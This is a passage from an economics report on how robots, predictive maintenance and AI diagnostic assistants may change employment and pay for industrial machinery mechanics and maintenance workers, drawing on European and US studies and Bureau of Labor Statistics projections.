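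Savings on maintenance are unlikely to produce that much growth by themselves. Suppose maintenance labour makes up 5 percent of the plant's costs. Cutting it by 28 percent lowers total costs by 1.4 percent. Even if the plant passed the whole saving on to customers, that 1.4 percent price cut would have to raise sales by 39 percent to keep the same number of mechanics employed. A single plant might come close by winning orders from rivals, whose own mechanics would then have less work, but a whole industry could hardly do so. If an industry does keep as many mechanics, the more likely reason is growth from some other source, or new machines it would have bought anyway.

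Better maintenance can even reduce the number of machines a plant needs. If fewer breakdowns let each machine produce 5 percent more, the plant can make its old output with about 190 machines instead of 200, and it needs 13.7 mechanics instead of 14.4. A plant that could not keep up with its orders would keep all 200 machines and sell the extra output.

The identity leaves out several things that soften the result. One is the maintenance work that many plants leave undone. If the mechanics used to skip 4,000 hours of useful preventive work each year for lack of time, they can now do it, and the plant needs 17 mechanics. A one-off backlog helps only until it is cleared. The two systems free 8,400 hours a year, so a backlog of that size would keep all 20 mechanics busy for one year.

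False alarms also create work. If each machine triggers six needless one-hour inspections a year, the plant needs another 0.8 of a mechanic. Shift cover also sets a minimum number of mechanics, however good the software is. Keeping one on site around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year, which requires 5.8 mechanics, so a plant that wants three on site at all times must employ 17 or 18.

The example also leaves out the effects on operators and hiring. The extra 78 machines that would save the mechanics' jobs may be robots that do what operators used to do. If each robot replaced one operator, the plant would lose 78 operators to keep between five and six mechanics. The evidence on robots in the next section therefore has to cover both groups. The plant could also go from 20 mechanics to 14 without layoffs, by not replacing those who retire. Hellsten and colleagues found that after large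 machinery purchases, Danish firms adjusted their production workforce mainly by hiring less. In that case, the loss falls on apprentices the plant would otherwise have taken on.

Finally, the identity treats every hour of a mechanic's work as equal, whoever does it. It cannot show whether the 14 people still employed are better or worse paid than the 20 were.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that a job's pay depends on which tasks automation removes as well as how many. They define expertise as the ability to perform particular tasks that not everyone can. It is worth money only if it is scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with school crossing guards and air traffic controllers, who both prevent collisions. Guards need at most three days of training and earn around $40,000 a year, whereas controllers train for years and earn about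 $145,000.

Autor and Thompson assume that a person can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it, and that a worker must do all the tasks in a job that machines do not do. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the job. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the worker spends more time on the hard ones, produces more and earns more, but fewer people qualify. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, people with less training can do the rest and compete with the existing workers, whose pay falls. Autor and Thompson predict that employment in the job then rises.

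Their leading example is two office jobs that computers changed in opposite directions. Software took over routine bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with solving problems. The number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. For stock and inventory clerks, software took over the more demanding tasks, such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and left them with counting and shelving. The number of these clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million over the same period, while their average real pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour.

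To test the idea, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions for 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018 to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised its words are in ordinary reading. When a job's expertise rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations differ), its pay rose by about 18 percent relative to other jobs. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 percent lower employment. In contrast, a 10 percent increase in the number of tasks went with about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent higher employment. Adding tasks therefore acts like an increase in demand for workers, while raising expertise acts like a reduction in the number of people able to do the job.

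The word score is an imperfect measure, especially for factories. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that it overrates old-fashioned words such as "workpiece", the ordinary term for the piece a machine is cutting. They correct for rare words that ten-year-olds know, but "workpiece" is presumably not one of them. Their results also do not show clearly whether pay fell because existing workers earned less or because lower-paid people joined them. The difference matters a lot to a mechanic who has worked in the plant for twenty years.

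### The same sensor, two different jobs

Mechanics and machinery maintenance workers resemble the two kinds of clerk. Autor and Thompson do not discuss factory maintenance separately, so what follows is an inference from their argument. Suppose the expertise each maintenance task requires is scored from 1 to 10, with cleaning at 1, lubricating and record-keeping at 2, inspection at 4, repair at 7 and diagnosis at 9.

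A mechanic who inspects, keeps records, repairs and diagnoses has an average task score of 5.5. If sensors take over inspection, the average rises to 6. A machinery maintenance worker who cleans, lubricates and inspects has an average of 2.3. Inspection is this worker's hardest task, so the average falls to 1.5 if sensors take it over. The sensors should therefore raise the mechanic's pay and lower the maintenance worker's.

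An assistant that takes over diagnosis would have the opposite effect on the mechanic, whose average would fall to 4.3. The hardest task left would be repair, rated 7, compared with 9 for diagnosis, so the plant could hire people who can fit a bearing but can't work out why it failed. They would still have to weld, use a lathe and reassemble a pump correctly, and a good part of the barrier to entry would remain as long as no machine does that work.

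Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar comparison for aircraft mechanics, using three imagined AI tools. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The first tool, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras and microphones on a hard hat to direct an untrained person through each repair. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to lower pay even if airlines respond by hiring more technicians. The AMT Assistant (AMT stands for aviation maintenance technician) recommends tests and procedures to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer it, but concede that it would let novices compete for work that used to go to experienced mechanics. AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which is new work that hardly anyone does yet. Technology that creates new tasks like this is the only category they consider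 unambiguously good for workers. All three tools are hypothetical, as are the field trials that the essay describes for the AMT Assistant, so they illustrate the choices but are not evidence of what would happen.

Federal rules require aircraft mechanics to be certified or supervised by someone who is, so an airline could not simply hand the Automator to a newcomer. Most factory mechanics lack this protection, and a factory can usually give a newcomer such a tool to repair its pumps.

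When applied to maintenance, the expertise argument is weakest in its prediction that employment rises when a job becomes easier. Autor and Thompson assume that customers buy much more of a service once it becomes cheaper. They accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because businesses needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping. A factory likewise needs only a limited amount of repair. It may catch up on neglected work if mechanics become cheaper, but its pumps will not break more often. Machinery maintenance workers could fare even worse, since a plant might give their remaining cleaning and greasing to its machine operators and abolish the post.

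Autor and Thompson's data also include jobs that largely disappeared because of automation and, in some cases, foreign competition: lathe and milling machine operators, textile machine operators, office machine operators and telephone operators. Autor and Thompson say these cases run counter to their model, in which every job keeps some tasks that a machine cannot do. Maintenance jobs still have such tasks as long as robots cannot do work like taking a pump apart.

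### Telling the explanations apart

The task model and the expertise argument lead to different patterns of employment, pay and training for mechanics:

| What happens | Mechanics employed | Mechanics' pay | Training needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over tasks and output hardly grows | Falls | Falls | Not specified |
| Output grows strongly, or mechanics gain new tasks | Rises | Rises | Not specified; often rises with new tasks |
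| Machines take over the easy tasks | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Machines take over the expert tasks | Rises, if plants buy more maintenance when it is cheaper | Falls | Falls |

When employment and pay move in the same direction, the likely cause is a change in demand, whereas opposite movements are more likely to come from a change in the expertise the job requires. Growth in the number of mechanics therefore doesn't by itself show that AI complements them, because the job could also be getting easier and worse paid. If employment and pay both fall, AI could simply have displaced mechanics, or it could have taken over diagnosis in plants that have no additional repair work to offer them. The training that employers ask for in job advertisements would help to distinguish these two cases.

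In the example, the staffing identity also predicts that the number of mechanics per 100 machines falls from 10 to 7.2, whether or not the plant grows. If predictive maintenance and assistants save as much labour as their sellers promise, this ratio should fall in the plants that use them, even in an industry that is hiring.

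## What happened to workers in factories that installed robots?

Economists have tested the task model mainly on industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint, assemble and move parts. Robots are convenient to study because most factories import them, and trade statistics list them under their own product code. Denmark and the Netherlands also keep registers that link each employee to an employer and a wage, so researchers can follow a factory, and often the same workers, before and after it installs robots.

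Most of the evidence about maintenance mechanics is indirect, because researchers usually count them within a wider group, such as technicians and engineers.

### Production workers and technical staff

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed industrial firms in the Netherlands from 2009 to 2020. Only 218 of about 47,000 firms bought robots, but these were large and employed 6.8 percent of the workers. Their output grew about 15 percent more than that of comparable firms without robots, and their total working hours grew about 4 percent more. The share of value added that went to workers at the firms with robots fell by 4.6 percentage points.

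The team then separated the workers whose tasks a robot could do from everyone else. In one version, the first group was blue-collar workers in routine jobs, roughly a tenth of the workforce. After a firm adopted robots, hourly wages fell by about 5.4 percent for this group and rose by about 3.4 percent for the others. The pattern was similar when the team instead defined the first group as workers with little schooling, or as workers in occupations whose titles mention work that robots do, such as welding or painting.

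These numbers overstate the effect of robots on individual workers, because firms that later bought robots already employed people with unusually high earning power in the jobs that robots can't do. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared each worker's pay with the same worker's pay in other years, which removes fixed differences between people. The gain shrank to 1.5 percent and the loss to about 1 percent, which could be due to chance. The gap between the groups is more certain. Within the same firm and year, robots lowered exposed workers' wages by about 2.3 percent relative to those of their colleagues.

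Existing employees at firms that bought robots worked about 2 percent fewer hours afterwards, even though the firms' total hours rose, so new recruits must account for the growth. Workers aged 55 and over fared worse than younger ones, and women fared worse than men. The team suspects that strict Dutch rules on dismissal kept more people from losing their jobs outright.

Mechanics would probably count among the others, since finding faults is not routine and these robots do not repair machines. But that group also includes managers, engineers and office staff, so its average gain of 1.5 percent may not reflect what happened to mechanics.

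*Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum 2019) comes closer to covering maintenance workers, because one of the groups it tracks includes skilled technicians. It follows 454 Danish firms that imported robots, spending $311,000 on average, usually in a single year. Each was paired with a firm in the same industry that had no robots but had similar sales and spent a similar share of its wage bill on line workers over the previous three years. Four years after the purchase, the robot users' sales had risen by about 20 percent relative to their pairs, and their total wage bill by 8 percent. They spent about 20 percent less on production workers, such as welders and assemblers, and about 30 percent more on "tech workers", meaning skilled technicians, engineers and researchers.

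Spending on tech workers rose by less money than spending on line workers fell. Before adoption, line workers received about 40 percent of the wage bill and tech workers 16 percent, so a fall of a fifth for line workers equals about 8 percent of the original wage bill, and a 30 percent rise for tech workers equals about 5 percent. Since the total wage bill grew, these averages imply that the firms also spent more on other staff. The 30 percent rise does not necessarily mean more mechanics, because a firm that hired two engineers to program its robots and left its maintenance crew unchanged would also have spent more on tech workers.

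Humlum also built a model of the whole Danish economy to estimate effects beyond the firms that bought robots. In the model, robots lowered the real wages of production workers in manufacturing by 6 percent, raised those of tech workers by 2.3 percent, and raised the average wage by 0.8 percent. Older production workers lost the most, because younger ones had time to move into technical and other occupations. Without these moves, production workers' wage losses would have been five times as large.

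Hellsten and colleagues found that Danish firms hired fewer production workers after large machinery purchases. They also studied the firms' online job advertisements. The skills that firms asked for in production and elementary jobs did not change noticeably, but the proportion of these workers who took adult retraining courses rose by 5 percentage points. For managers and professionals, demand for soft skills rose by 8 points. The retraining is encouraging for people who keep their jobs, but what it means for maintenance is less clear, since a course might teach an operator to clear a robot fault or to drive a forklift.

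*Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age* (Deng, Müller and colleagues, 2023) found that German plants that adopted robots for the first time increased their employment, and that no occupational or age group shrank. Germany makes robots itself, so import records are a poor guide to who uses them. The study instead added questions about robots to a national survey of workplaces and linked the answers to social security records. The numbers of technicians, engineers and managers grew because the plants hired more of them, while departures stayed the same. Among technicians and engineers, most of the increase was in middle-aged workers.

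The number of low-skilled manual workers stayed level, but turnover among them rose sharply as plants both lost and hired more of them. Across the workforce, middle-aged and older employees left at higher rates, and plants recruited more young people. The number of jobs at a plant could therefore stay the same even if some older workers had left and were looking for work.

The most direct evidence on maintenance skills comes from a US study, *Robots and Work* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2025). It compared manufacturing plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 with plants in the same industry and labour market that did not. Adopters' job postings rose by about 150 percent and their employment by about 15 percent. Employers wanted more design, maintenance and other technical skills from people who work with robots. An earlier version, *The Effects of Robots on the Workplace*, reported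 that most jobs kept their old mix of skills and that the change in skills, which included repair and programming, came from the robotised part of the plant.

Demand for maintenance skills can rise without a matching rise in demand for mechanics. A new robot adds motors, gearboxes and sensors for the maintenance crew to repair. But if the plant expects its robot operators to do basic upkeep, they take over some of the crew's easier work. Both changes would increase the number of job advertisements that mention maintenance. In Autor and Thompson's terms, mechanics who lose the easy tasks may end up better paid, but in a smaller crew.

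*Anatomy of Automation* (Baksy, Chandler and Lambert, 2025) uses a survey of British manufacturing sites from 2005 to 2023. Employment rose by about 8 percent after a site's first robots and by about 6 percent after its first computer numerical control (CNC) machine, which cuts metal parts to a programmed design. The proportion of manufacturing workers on site did not change noticeably in either case. But when sites that already had CNC machines bought more, their employment grew faster and the proportion of manufacturing workers fell. Firms may need experience with a machine before they reorganise work around it, in which case a study that stops after a few years would miss part of the effect. CNC machines mainly automate the work of trained machinists, so automation can threaten skilled trades too.

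### Growing firms buy robots

A serious objection to all these employment gains is that rising demand, not robots, may have caused them. A robot costs a lot at the start and then saves a little on every unit, so it pays best for a firm that expects to sell a great deal. A firm with a full order book may therefore buy robots and hire people in the same year. A researcher who compares that firm with a stagnant rival will wrongly attribute the new jobs to the robots.

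In Humlum's data, a typical firm that bought robots had about 58 employees the year before it adopted them, while a typical firm without robots in the same industry had about 11. Pairing firms by past sales removes that difference but doesn't account for what managers know about the future. Suppose a parts maker signs a three-year contract with a car company, then buys robots and recruits technicians. Its past sales may match those of a firm with no such contract. Humlum has to assume that similar firms made different choices only because robots were harder or more expensive for some of them to install.

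In *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023) studied 57,110 French manufacturers between 1994 and 2013, of which 859 imported robots. A simple comparison gave the usual result that employment was about 11 percent higher after adoption. But the robot buyers had already been growing faster than other firms for five years before they bought, and their lead in employment growth gradually disappeared after the purchase.

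The team then looked for a source of automation unrelated to orders. They measured how many of each firm's workers in 1994 had jobs that robots could do, and combined this with how well its industry suited robots. A firm with many welders in an industry suited to robots was likely to automate whether or not business was good. Firms that scored high on this measure reduced their employment more than others did, and their value added per worker rose.

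Their model also shows why the same technology can create jobs in one factory and remove them in another. Let κ be the share of tasks that machines do. A small increase in κ raises employment at the firm only if

(σ − 1) × ln(w/r) > 1 / (1 − κ)

Here σ is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent, and w/r is the cost of a worker divided by the cost of a machine for the same task. Suppose σ is 4, the value that Humlum assumes for Danish firms, and the machine costs half as much as the worker. The left side is then about 2.1. If machines do 20 percent of the factory's tasks, the right side is 1.25 and the factory hires. If they do 60 percent, the right side is 2.5 and the factory cuts jobs. If the machine is a fifth cheaper than the worker, the left side drops to 0.67, and employment falls no matter how few tasks the factory has automated.

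The French estimates have problems of their own. Deng and colleagues point out that an earlier version implied that robots raised value added per worker by 230 percent and cut employment by 43 percent, which is hard to believe. The French data also leave out the country's two biggest carmakers. Philippe Aghion and co-authors used the same data but counted all industrial equipment rather than only robots, and found job gains. Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute the difference to the broader measure, since ordinary equipment is more likely than a robot to need workers alongside it. To support their own result, they cite James Bessen and co-authors, who found that Dutch workers became more likely to leave their employer after it spent heavily on outside automation services.

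The direction of the French result is therefore more reliable than its size, and the claim that robots add jobs at the firms that buy them is doubtful. The evidence for a shift from production to technical work is stronger. A firm with many orders would want more welders and more technicians, so high demand is unlikely to explain why Danish firms spent less on welders and more on technicians.

### What happened at competitors

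Even if firms that use robots do increase their workers' hours, part of the increase may come at the expense of rivals. In the Netherlands, a 4.3 percent increase in hours at firms with 6.8 percent of the workers adds only about 0.3 percent to total hours. That gain would disappear if all the other firms cut their hours by slightly more than 0.3 percent.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that robots cut hours at competing Dutch firms by much more than they raised them at the firms that installed them. They measured competition by the share of sales in a narrow industry that went to other firms with robots. When this share rose by one standard deviation, hours at firms without robots fell by 6 percent and their value added by 4.4 percent. A twentieth of that effect on hours would be enough to cancel the gain at the adopters. To make sure they were not just measuring a boom or slump in certain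 Dutch industries, they predicted competition from how many robots the same industries in South Korea and Taiwan had installed five years earlier.

At rival firms, an increase in competition of the same size raised hourly wages by about 3 percent for workers whose tasks robots could not do, probably because firms that used robots were trying to hire them. A mechanic at a rival could get a better offer elsewhere even as their own plant shrank.

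In the United States, Adrianto and colleagues also found that plants without robots lost employment, and that gains and losses roughly cancelled out across each industry. In Britain, Baksy and colleagues found that employment rose at competing sites as well as at those with robots. They estimated positive effects on whole industries, though some of these were statistically weak. One possible reason is that an industry with strong demand will have both more robots and growing competitors, which is the selection problem again, this time at the industry level. The Dutch method guards against this better, so I would not take the British result as evidence that robots help competitors in general.

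Regional studies count the gains and losses together. Researchers rarely know how many robots each region has, so they predict the number:

new robots per worker in a region = sum over industries of (the industry's share of the region's jobs × new robots per worker in that industry nationally)

Between 1994 and 2014, German car manufacturing added more than 100 robots per thousand workers. The method therefore predicts that a county with a tenth of its jobs in car plants gained more than 10 robots per thousand workers from that industry alone. Demand for one firm's products has little effect on this prediction, which is why the method helps with the selection problem.

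Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of robots in Germany in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*. Counties predicted to have more robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained as many in services, particularly services to other businesses. Existing manufacturing workers tended to stay longer at their plants, where they moved into new tasks and better-paid occupations. Those who had to leave their plant or industry lost earnings and did not easily recover them. The job losses were greatest where unions were weak.

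Most of the loss fell on young people looking for their first job, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and started in services instead. More of them also chose university over vocational training. Since Germany trains most of its skilled factory workers through vocational training, regions with many robots may eventually need more maintenance workers while fewer school-leavers are learning the work.

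American results are less favourable on the whole. According to Baksy and colleagues, Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2020 that one extra robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a region's population in work by 0.4 percentage points. Dauth and colleagues put the loss of manufacturing jobs in Germany at about half the American size. But the American effect may have changed over time. In *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, Chung and Lee (2023) found that between 2005 and 2016 robots at first replaced workers and later added to local employment, mainly because of the car industry.

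### Robots and the pace of work

People who keep their jobs may find them harder. Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer (2020), in *Does robotization affect job quality?*, compared 80 regions in 12 European countries between 1995 and 2005. They scored work intensity from 0 to 100, using a survey that asks workers about speed, deadlines and time pressure, and about whether machines, targets, customers or bosses set their pace.

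Each additional robot per thousand workers worsened a region's score by about 5 points, most of a standard deviation. The average rose from 0.8 to about 2.1 robots per thousand workers over the decade, so the total effect was fairly large. The researchers found no clear effect on workers' skills, their freedom to organise their work, or the physical environment (noise, heavy loads, tiring positions). The lack of a clear physical effect is a little surprising, since robots usually get the heaviest and most repetitive tasks. Antón and colleagues cite other studies that found fewer injuries in American workplaces with more robots.

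Antón and colleagues suggest that robots tie people to the machine's rhythm and make it easier for managers to monitor them. For mechanics, the pressure more likely comes from the cost of a stoppage. When robots pass parts to one another along a line, a single failed gripper can stop all of them, and everyone waits for the mechanic. This is my inference, because the survey covers workers in manufacturing, mining, energy and construction but doesn't separate out mechanics.

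The evidence on work intensity is also thinner than the evidence on jobs. It ends in 2005, partly because the financial crisis would have distorted later years. A German study by Gihleb and co-authors, cited by Antón and colleagues, found no effect on intensity. But the study could only compare occupations with each other, so it would have missed changes within an occupation, such as welders having to work faster.

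### How far the results apply to AI

Robots and maintenance AI differ for mechanics mainly in how they affect the amount of repair work. A robot is one more machine to maintain, whereas prediction systems and assistants cut the hours of work each machine needs and add little equipment apart from some sensors. The growth in technical staff that Humlum and Deng and colleagues found may therefore not occur in a plant that buys diagnostic software.

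A mechanic facing such software is therefore more like the welder in the robot studies than the technician, because the software is aimed at the mechanic's own task. The harm to workers like the welder was not always severe. In the Netherlands, individual workers' wages hardly fell on average, and German plants kept as many low-skilled workers as before. But these workers had fewer hours or faced more turnover, and firms hired fewer newcomers.

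Some AI will reach factories inside robots, for example as a camera system that lets a robot arm pick parts from a jumbled bin. The robot studies apply more directly to these cases, and mechanics get another machine to repair.

Robots in Danish factories cost $311,000 on average, a large one-off purchase that favoured big firms, and slower rivals lost business to them. Software often costs less up front, although a plant with old machines may have to spend heavily on sensors and data. If rivals can buy the same system within a year, the first plant to adopt it has little time to win their customers, and it loses the growth that might have protected its mechanics' jobs.

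Genz, Gregory and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Workers Adjust When Firms Adopt New Technologies?*, compared older and newer digital technology. They surveyed 2,032 German workplaces in 2016 and linked the answers to the employment records of 172,714 people who had worked there in 2011. About half of the firms had invested mainly in older digital tools, such as computers, CNC machines and industrial robots. Another 22 percent had invested mainly in connected systems that run largely on their own, including AI and "smart factories". The rest used mostly non-digital equipment and served as the comparison group.

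Workers at firms with the older tools spent more days in employment over the next five years and earned more in total. At firms with the newer systems, wages grew faster, but days in employment and total earnings did not rise significantly. Workers with vocational training benefited more than university graduates, which is a hopeful sign for mechanics. But the gains seemed to come from service firms rather than manufacturers, and people in IT jobs gained most.

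The newer category includes cloud computing and online platforms as well as AI, so Genz and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of AI. They measured investment between 2011 and 2016, several years before factories could buy maintenance assistants built on large language models.

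## Is demand for maintenance workers rising or falling?

American employers need more industrial machinery mechanics every year, but far fewer machinery maintenance workers than a decade ago. National occupation statistics are a better guide to these trends than studies of robot buyers, because they cover every kind of employer and count mechanics separately from engineers. They don't record which plants use AI, so they can't show whether AI is the reason a trade is growing or shrinking.

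### Projections to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that from 2024 to 2034 the number of mechanics would grow by 16 percent from 439,600, the number of machinery maintenance workers would fall by 3 percent, and the number of millwrights would stay the same. Its reasons were that automated machinery needs upkeep, mechanics are taking over simpler tasks, and predictive maintenance makes scheduling more efficient. If mechanics also do the greasing and inspecting, and only when a machine needs it, a plant has less use for a separate worker with those duties.

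The next edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), came out in August 2026. It projects that total employment will grow by only 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035, and that production occupations, such as assemblers and machine operators, will shrink by 0.4 percent as factories automate. Assessment.com's *Industrial Machinery Mechanics*, a career guide that reproduces the agency's figures, shows the number of mechanics rising by 17.8 percent over the same period, from 446,900 to 526,600. Two more guides on the website, *Maintenance Workers, Machinery* and *Millwrights*, use the same table and show a fall of 1.9 percent for machinery maintenance workers and a rise of 0.9 percent for millwrights. Arizona State University's *Maintenance Workers, Machinery* page shows a rise of 2 percent for the maintenance workers instead, but the two figures for 2035 differ by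 only about 3,500 jobs.

The growth forecast for mechanics has been steady, at 17, 16 and then 17.8 percent in three successive editions, but the forecasts for the smaller occupations have changed. For 2023 to 2033, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of machinery maintenance workers to increase by 8 percent and millwrights by 5 percent. A year later, it expected a small decline for machinery maintenance workers and no change for millwrights. The safest reading is that employment in both occupations will stay roughly flat.

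### How the 2016 forecast turned out

CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights* reproduces the agency's projections for 2016 to 2026. The agency counted 476,100 jobs in the three occupations in 2016 and expected 32,400 more by 2026, for a total of about 508,500. There were 538,300 in 2024 and 547,300 in 2025. The growth from 2016 to 2025 was more than twice what the agency had forecast for the full decade, and almost all of it was in one occupation.

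| | Jobs, 2016 | Jobs, 2025 | Projected jobs, 2035 | Median pay, 2016 | Median pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 346,900 | 446,900 | 526,600 | $50,040 | $64,520 |
| Machinery maintenance workers | 89,700 | 59,700 | 58,600 | $44,550 | $60,850 |
| Millwrights | 39,500 | 40,700 | 41,000 | $52,440 | $65,700 |

The number of mechanics rose by 29 percent, while the number of machinery maintenance workers fell by a third. In 2016 the agency had expected computer-controlled machines to raise demand for both. Most of the fall came early, and by 2023 only 59,000 maintenance workers were left. Assistants built on large language models were barely on the market by then, so they can't have caused the decline.

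The comparison holds only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted the same jobs in both years. Its descriptions of the three occupations are almost identical in the old and new editions, including the rule that maintenance workers generally leave major repairs to mechanics. But in a review of its past projections, the Bureau warns that changes in survey methods and classifications make detailed occupations hard to evaluate. Plants may also have changed job titles. If a plant starts calling its maintenance workers mechanics, the statistics show one occupation shrinking and the other growing even though the work is the same. Retitling could explain part of the 30,000 lost jobs, but not the 71,200 that the three occupations gained together.

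Fewer of the new jobs were in factories than the totals suggest. Manufacturers employed 54 percent of the group in 2016 and 52 percent in 2023, but because the group grew, they added roughly 19,000 jobs. Wholesale trade's share rose from 9 to 13 percent, and it added roughly 26,000. These job figures are estimates because the agency rounds its percentages. The pattern may continue. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that manufacturing will add 41,200 mechanics' jobs from 2024 to 2034, more than in any other occupation, but only about three-fifths of all the new mechanics' jobs it projects. Some of the others will be with companies that repair factory machines under contract, so a factory could employ fewer mechanics while the trade grows.

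The Bureau of Labor Statistics' general record is similar to its record on mechanics. According to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, it correctly predicted whether an occupation would grow or shrink 82 percent of the time between 2004 and 2014. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, agrees that the agency often gets the direction right, but finds that it has underestimated total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. Technology caused the worst errors. For example, the agency projected 23 percent growth for data scientists, but their number grew by 553 percent.

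### What the projections assume about AI

To project an occupation, the agency first projects the labour force and the economy as a whole, then employment in each industry, and then the mix of occupations within each industry. For one occupation, the last step amounts to

jobs in the occupation = sum over industries of (jobs in the industry × the occupation's share of them)

If an industry employs a million people and 2 percent of them are mechanics, it has 20,000 mechanics. If it shrinks to 980,000 people but the mechanics' share rises to 2.4 percent, it has 23,520 mechanics, almost 18 percent more. The national projection must rely on a similar rise in the mechanics' share, since production jobs are not expected to grow.

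The Bureau of Labor Statistics extends these shares mostly from past trends and assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has before. If progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The agency also assumes full employment in the final year, so if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projection would show more output and the same number of jobs. AI could help some industries more than others, but the agency has no data on which ones and prefers not to guess. It does adjust its projections for individual occupations where it finds convincing evidence. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, most of these adjustments are in computing, the arts and media, business, sales and office work, and legal services, a list that does not include maintenance and repair.

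This method captures the repair work that new machines create better than the labour that AI saves. Factories have been adding robots and conveyors for decades, so past data already include the extra repairs. Diagnostic assistants are recent, so the data mostly omit any labour they save. The forecast for mechanics is therefore probably too high, although the agency tends to underestimate change, which would push the forecast in the other direction.

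The number of mechanics is projected to grow from 446,900 in 2025 to 526,600 in 2035. By a rough calculation, that growth would disappear if AI cut the labour each machine needs by 15 percent more than past trends imply. In the earlier example of a plant with 200 machines, a prediction system and an assistant together saved 28 percent. The same saving nationwide would leave about 379,000 mechanics in 2035, well below today's number. Nobody has measured such a saving nationally, and factories would need to adopt the software very widely to reach it.

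### Pay

Between 2016 and 2025, median pay rose by 29 percent for mechanics and 37 percent for machinery maintenance workers. American consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so mechanics lost a little purchasing power and maintenance workers gained a little, even as the number of mechanics grew and the number of maintenance workers fell. A typical mechanic earned 12 percent more than a typical maintenance worker in 2016 and 6 percent more in 2025.

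Autor and Thompson's expertise argument predicts this combination if the mechanic's job now requires less expertise on average and the maintenance worker's job requires more. The agency's remark that mechanics are absorbing simpler tasks could account for the mechanics' half even without AI, because a mechanic who also greases the conveyors spends less of the week on diagnosis. Retitling is a weaker explanation. If plants had promoted their best maintenance workers to mechanic in name only, the median pay of the remaining maintenance workers should have fallen, but it rose fastest of all.

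Pay also became more equal within the group. Between 2016 and 2024, the 10th percentile of pay across the three occupations rose by 41 percent, to $44,430, while the 90th percentile rose by only 22 percent, to $91,620. Low pay rose quickly across the American economy after the pandemic, so the narrowing is not unique to maintenance.

### Is there a shortage of mechanics?

The claim that mechanics are scarce usually comes from employers, who benefit from a larger pool of trained people whether or not the claim is true. Economists define a shortage as employers wanting to hire more mechanics at the current wage than are available. Official projections can't settle whether there is one, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics links the number of jobs to the number of workers and so does not project any overall shortage or surplus.

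Assessment.com reports 44,400 openings a year for mechanics until 2035. About 8,000 of these come from growth. The other 36,400 replace people who retire, otherwise leave the labour force or change occupation, and the figure doesn't separate these groups. An opening here is a post that someone will fill, not one that employers have failed to fill, so these figures don't measure a shortage. Production occupations have 867,700 openings a year even though employment in them is flat.

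Wages are a better test, because employers who can't find people should bid up their pay. Recently they have not done so for mechanics:

| | Median pay, May 2024 | Median pay, May 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | $63,760 | $64,520 | 1.2% |
| Machinery maintenance workers | $60,500 | $60,850 | 0.6% |
| Machinists and tool and die makers | $57,700 | $59,620 | 3.3% |
| Welders | $51,000 | $53,750 | 5.4% |
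| All occupations | $49,500 | $50,980 | 3.0% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for welders look much more like a shortage. One year is weak evidence, but the longer record is also discouraging. A shortage of experienced mechanics should have raised pay at the top of the scale, but pay rose least there.

These figures could miss a shortage. A plant that is short of mechanics may ask its existing ones to work overtime, which is common in the trade and which the agency's wage survey leaves out. It may also hire and train beginners, whose lower starting pay pulls the median down. The national median can also hide local shortages, as when a new plant opens in a town with few mechanics. The figures do rule out a severe national shortage that employers are trying to solve with higher basic pay.

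American figures don't measure demand in Europe, where the trend may differ. In Germany, for example, the shift from vocational training to university in regions with many robots could cause a shortage of mechanics even if employers' demand for them did not grow.

A labor shortage can hide displacement. Suppose a region's factories want 100 mechanics, can find only 85, and buy software that lets 85 do the work of 100. Nobody loses a job and recorded employment stays at 85, but demand has fallen by 15, and the unfilled posts that might have gone to apprentices no longer exist. The existing mechanics also lose the bargaining power they had over pay while factories were competing for them.

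The same shortage makes the displacement much less harmful, because a plant can cut an unfilled post without dismissing anyone. Normal departures also reduce the need for dismissals. Based on the openings figures, about 7.5 percent of mechanics leave the occupation each year. A plant that needed 14 mechanics instead of 20 could get there in four and a half years by not replacing those who leave, and sooner if some moved to other plants.

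Machinery maintenance jobs may already have declined without layoffs. The occupation lost about 3,300 jobs a year between 2016 and 2025. At the exit rate the projections now assume, more than 5,000 workers would have left each year, so employers could have cut a third of the jobs over that period without dismissing anyone. National totals don't show whether they did, because they don't separate retirements from layoffs, and one plant may have dismissed people while another was hiring.

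### Scores of exposure to AI

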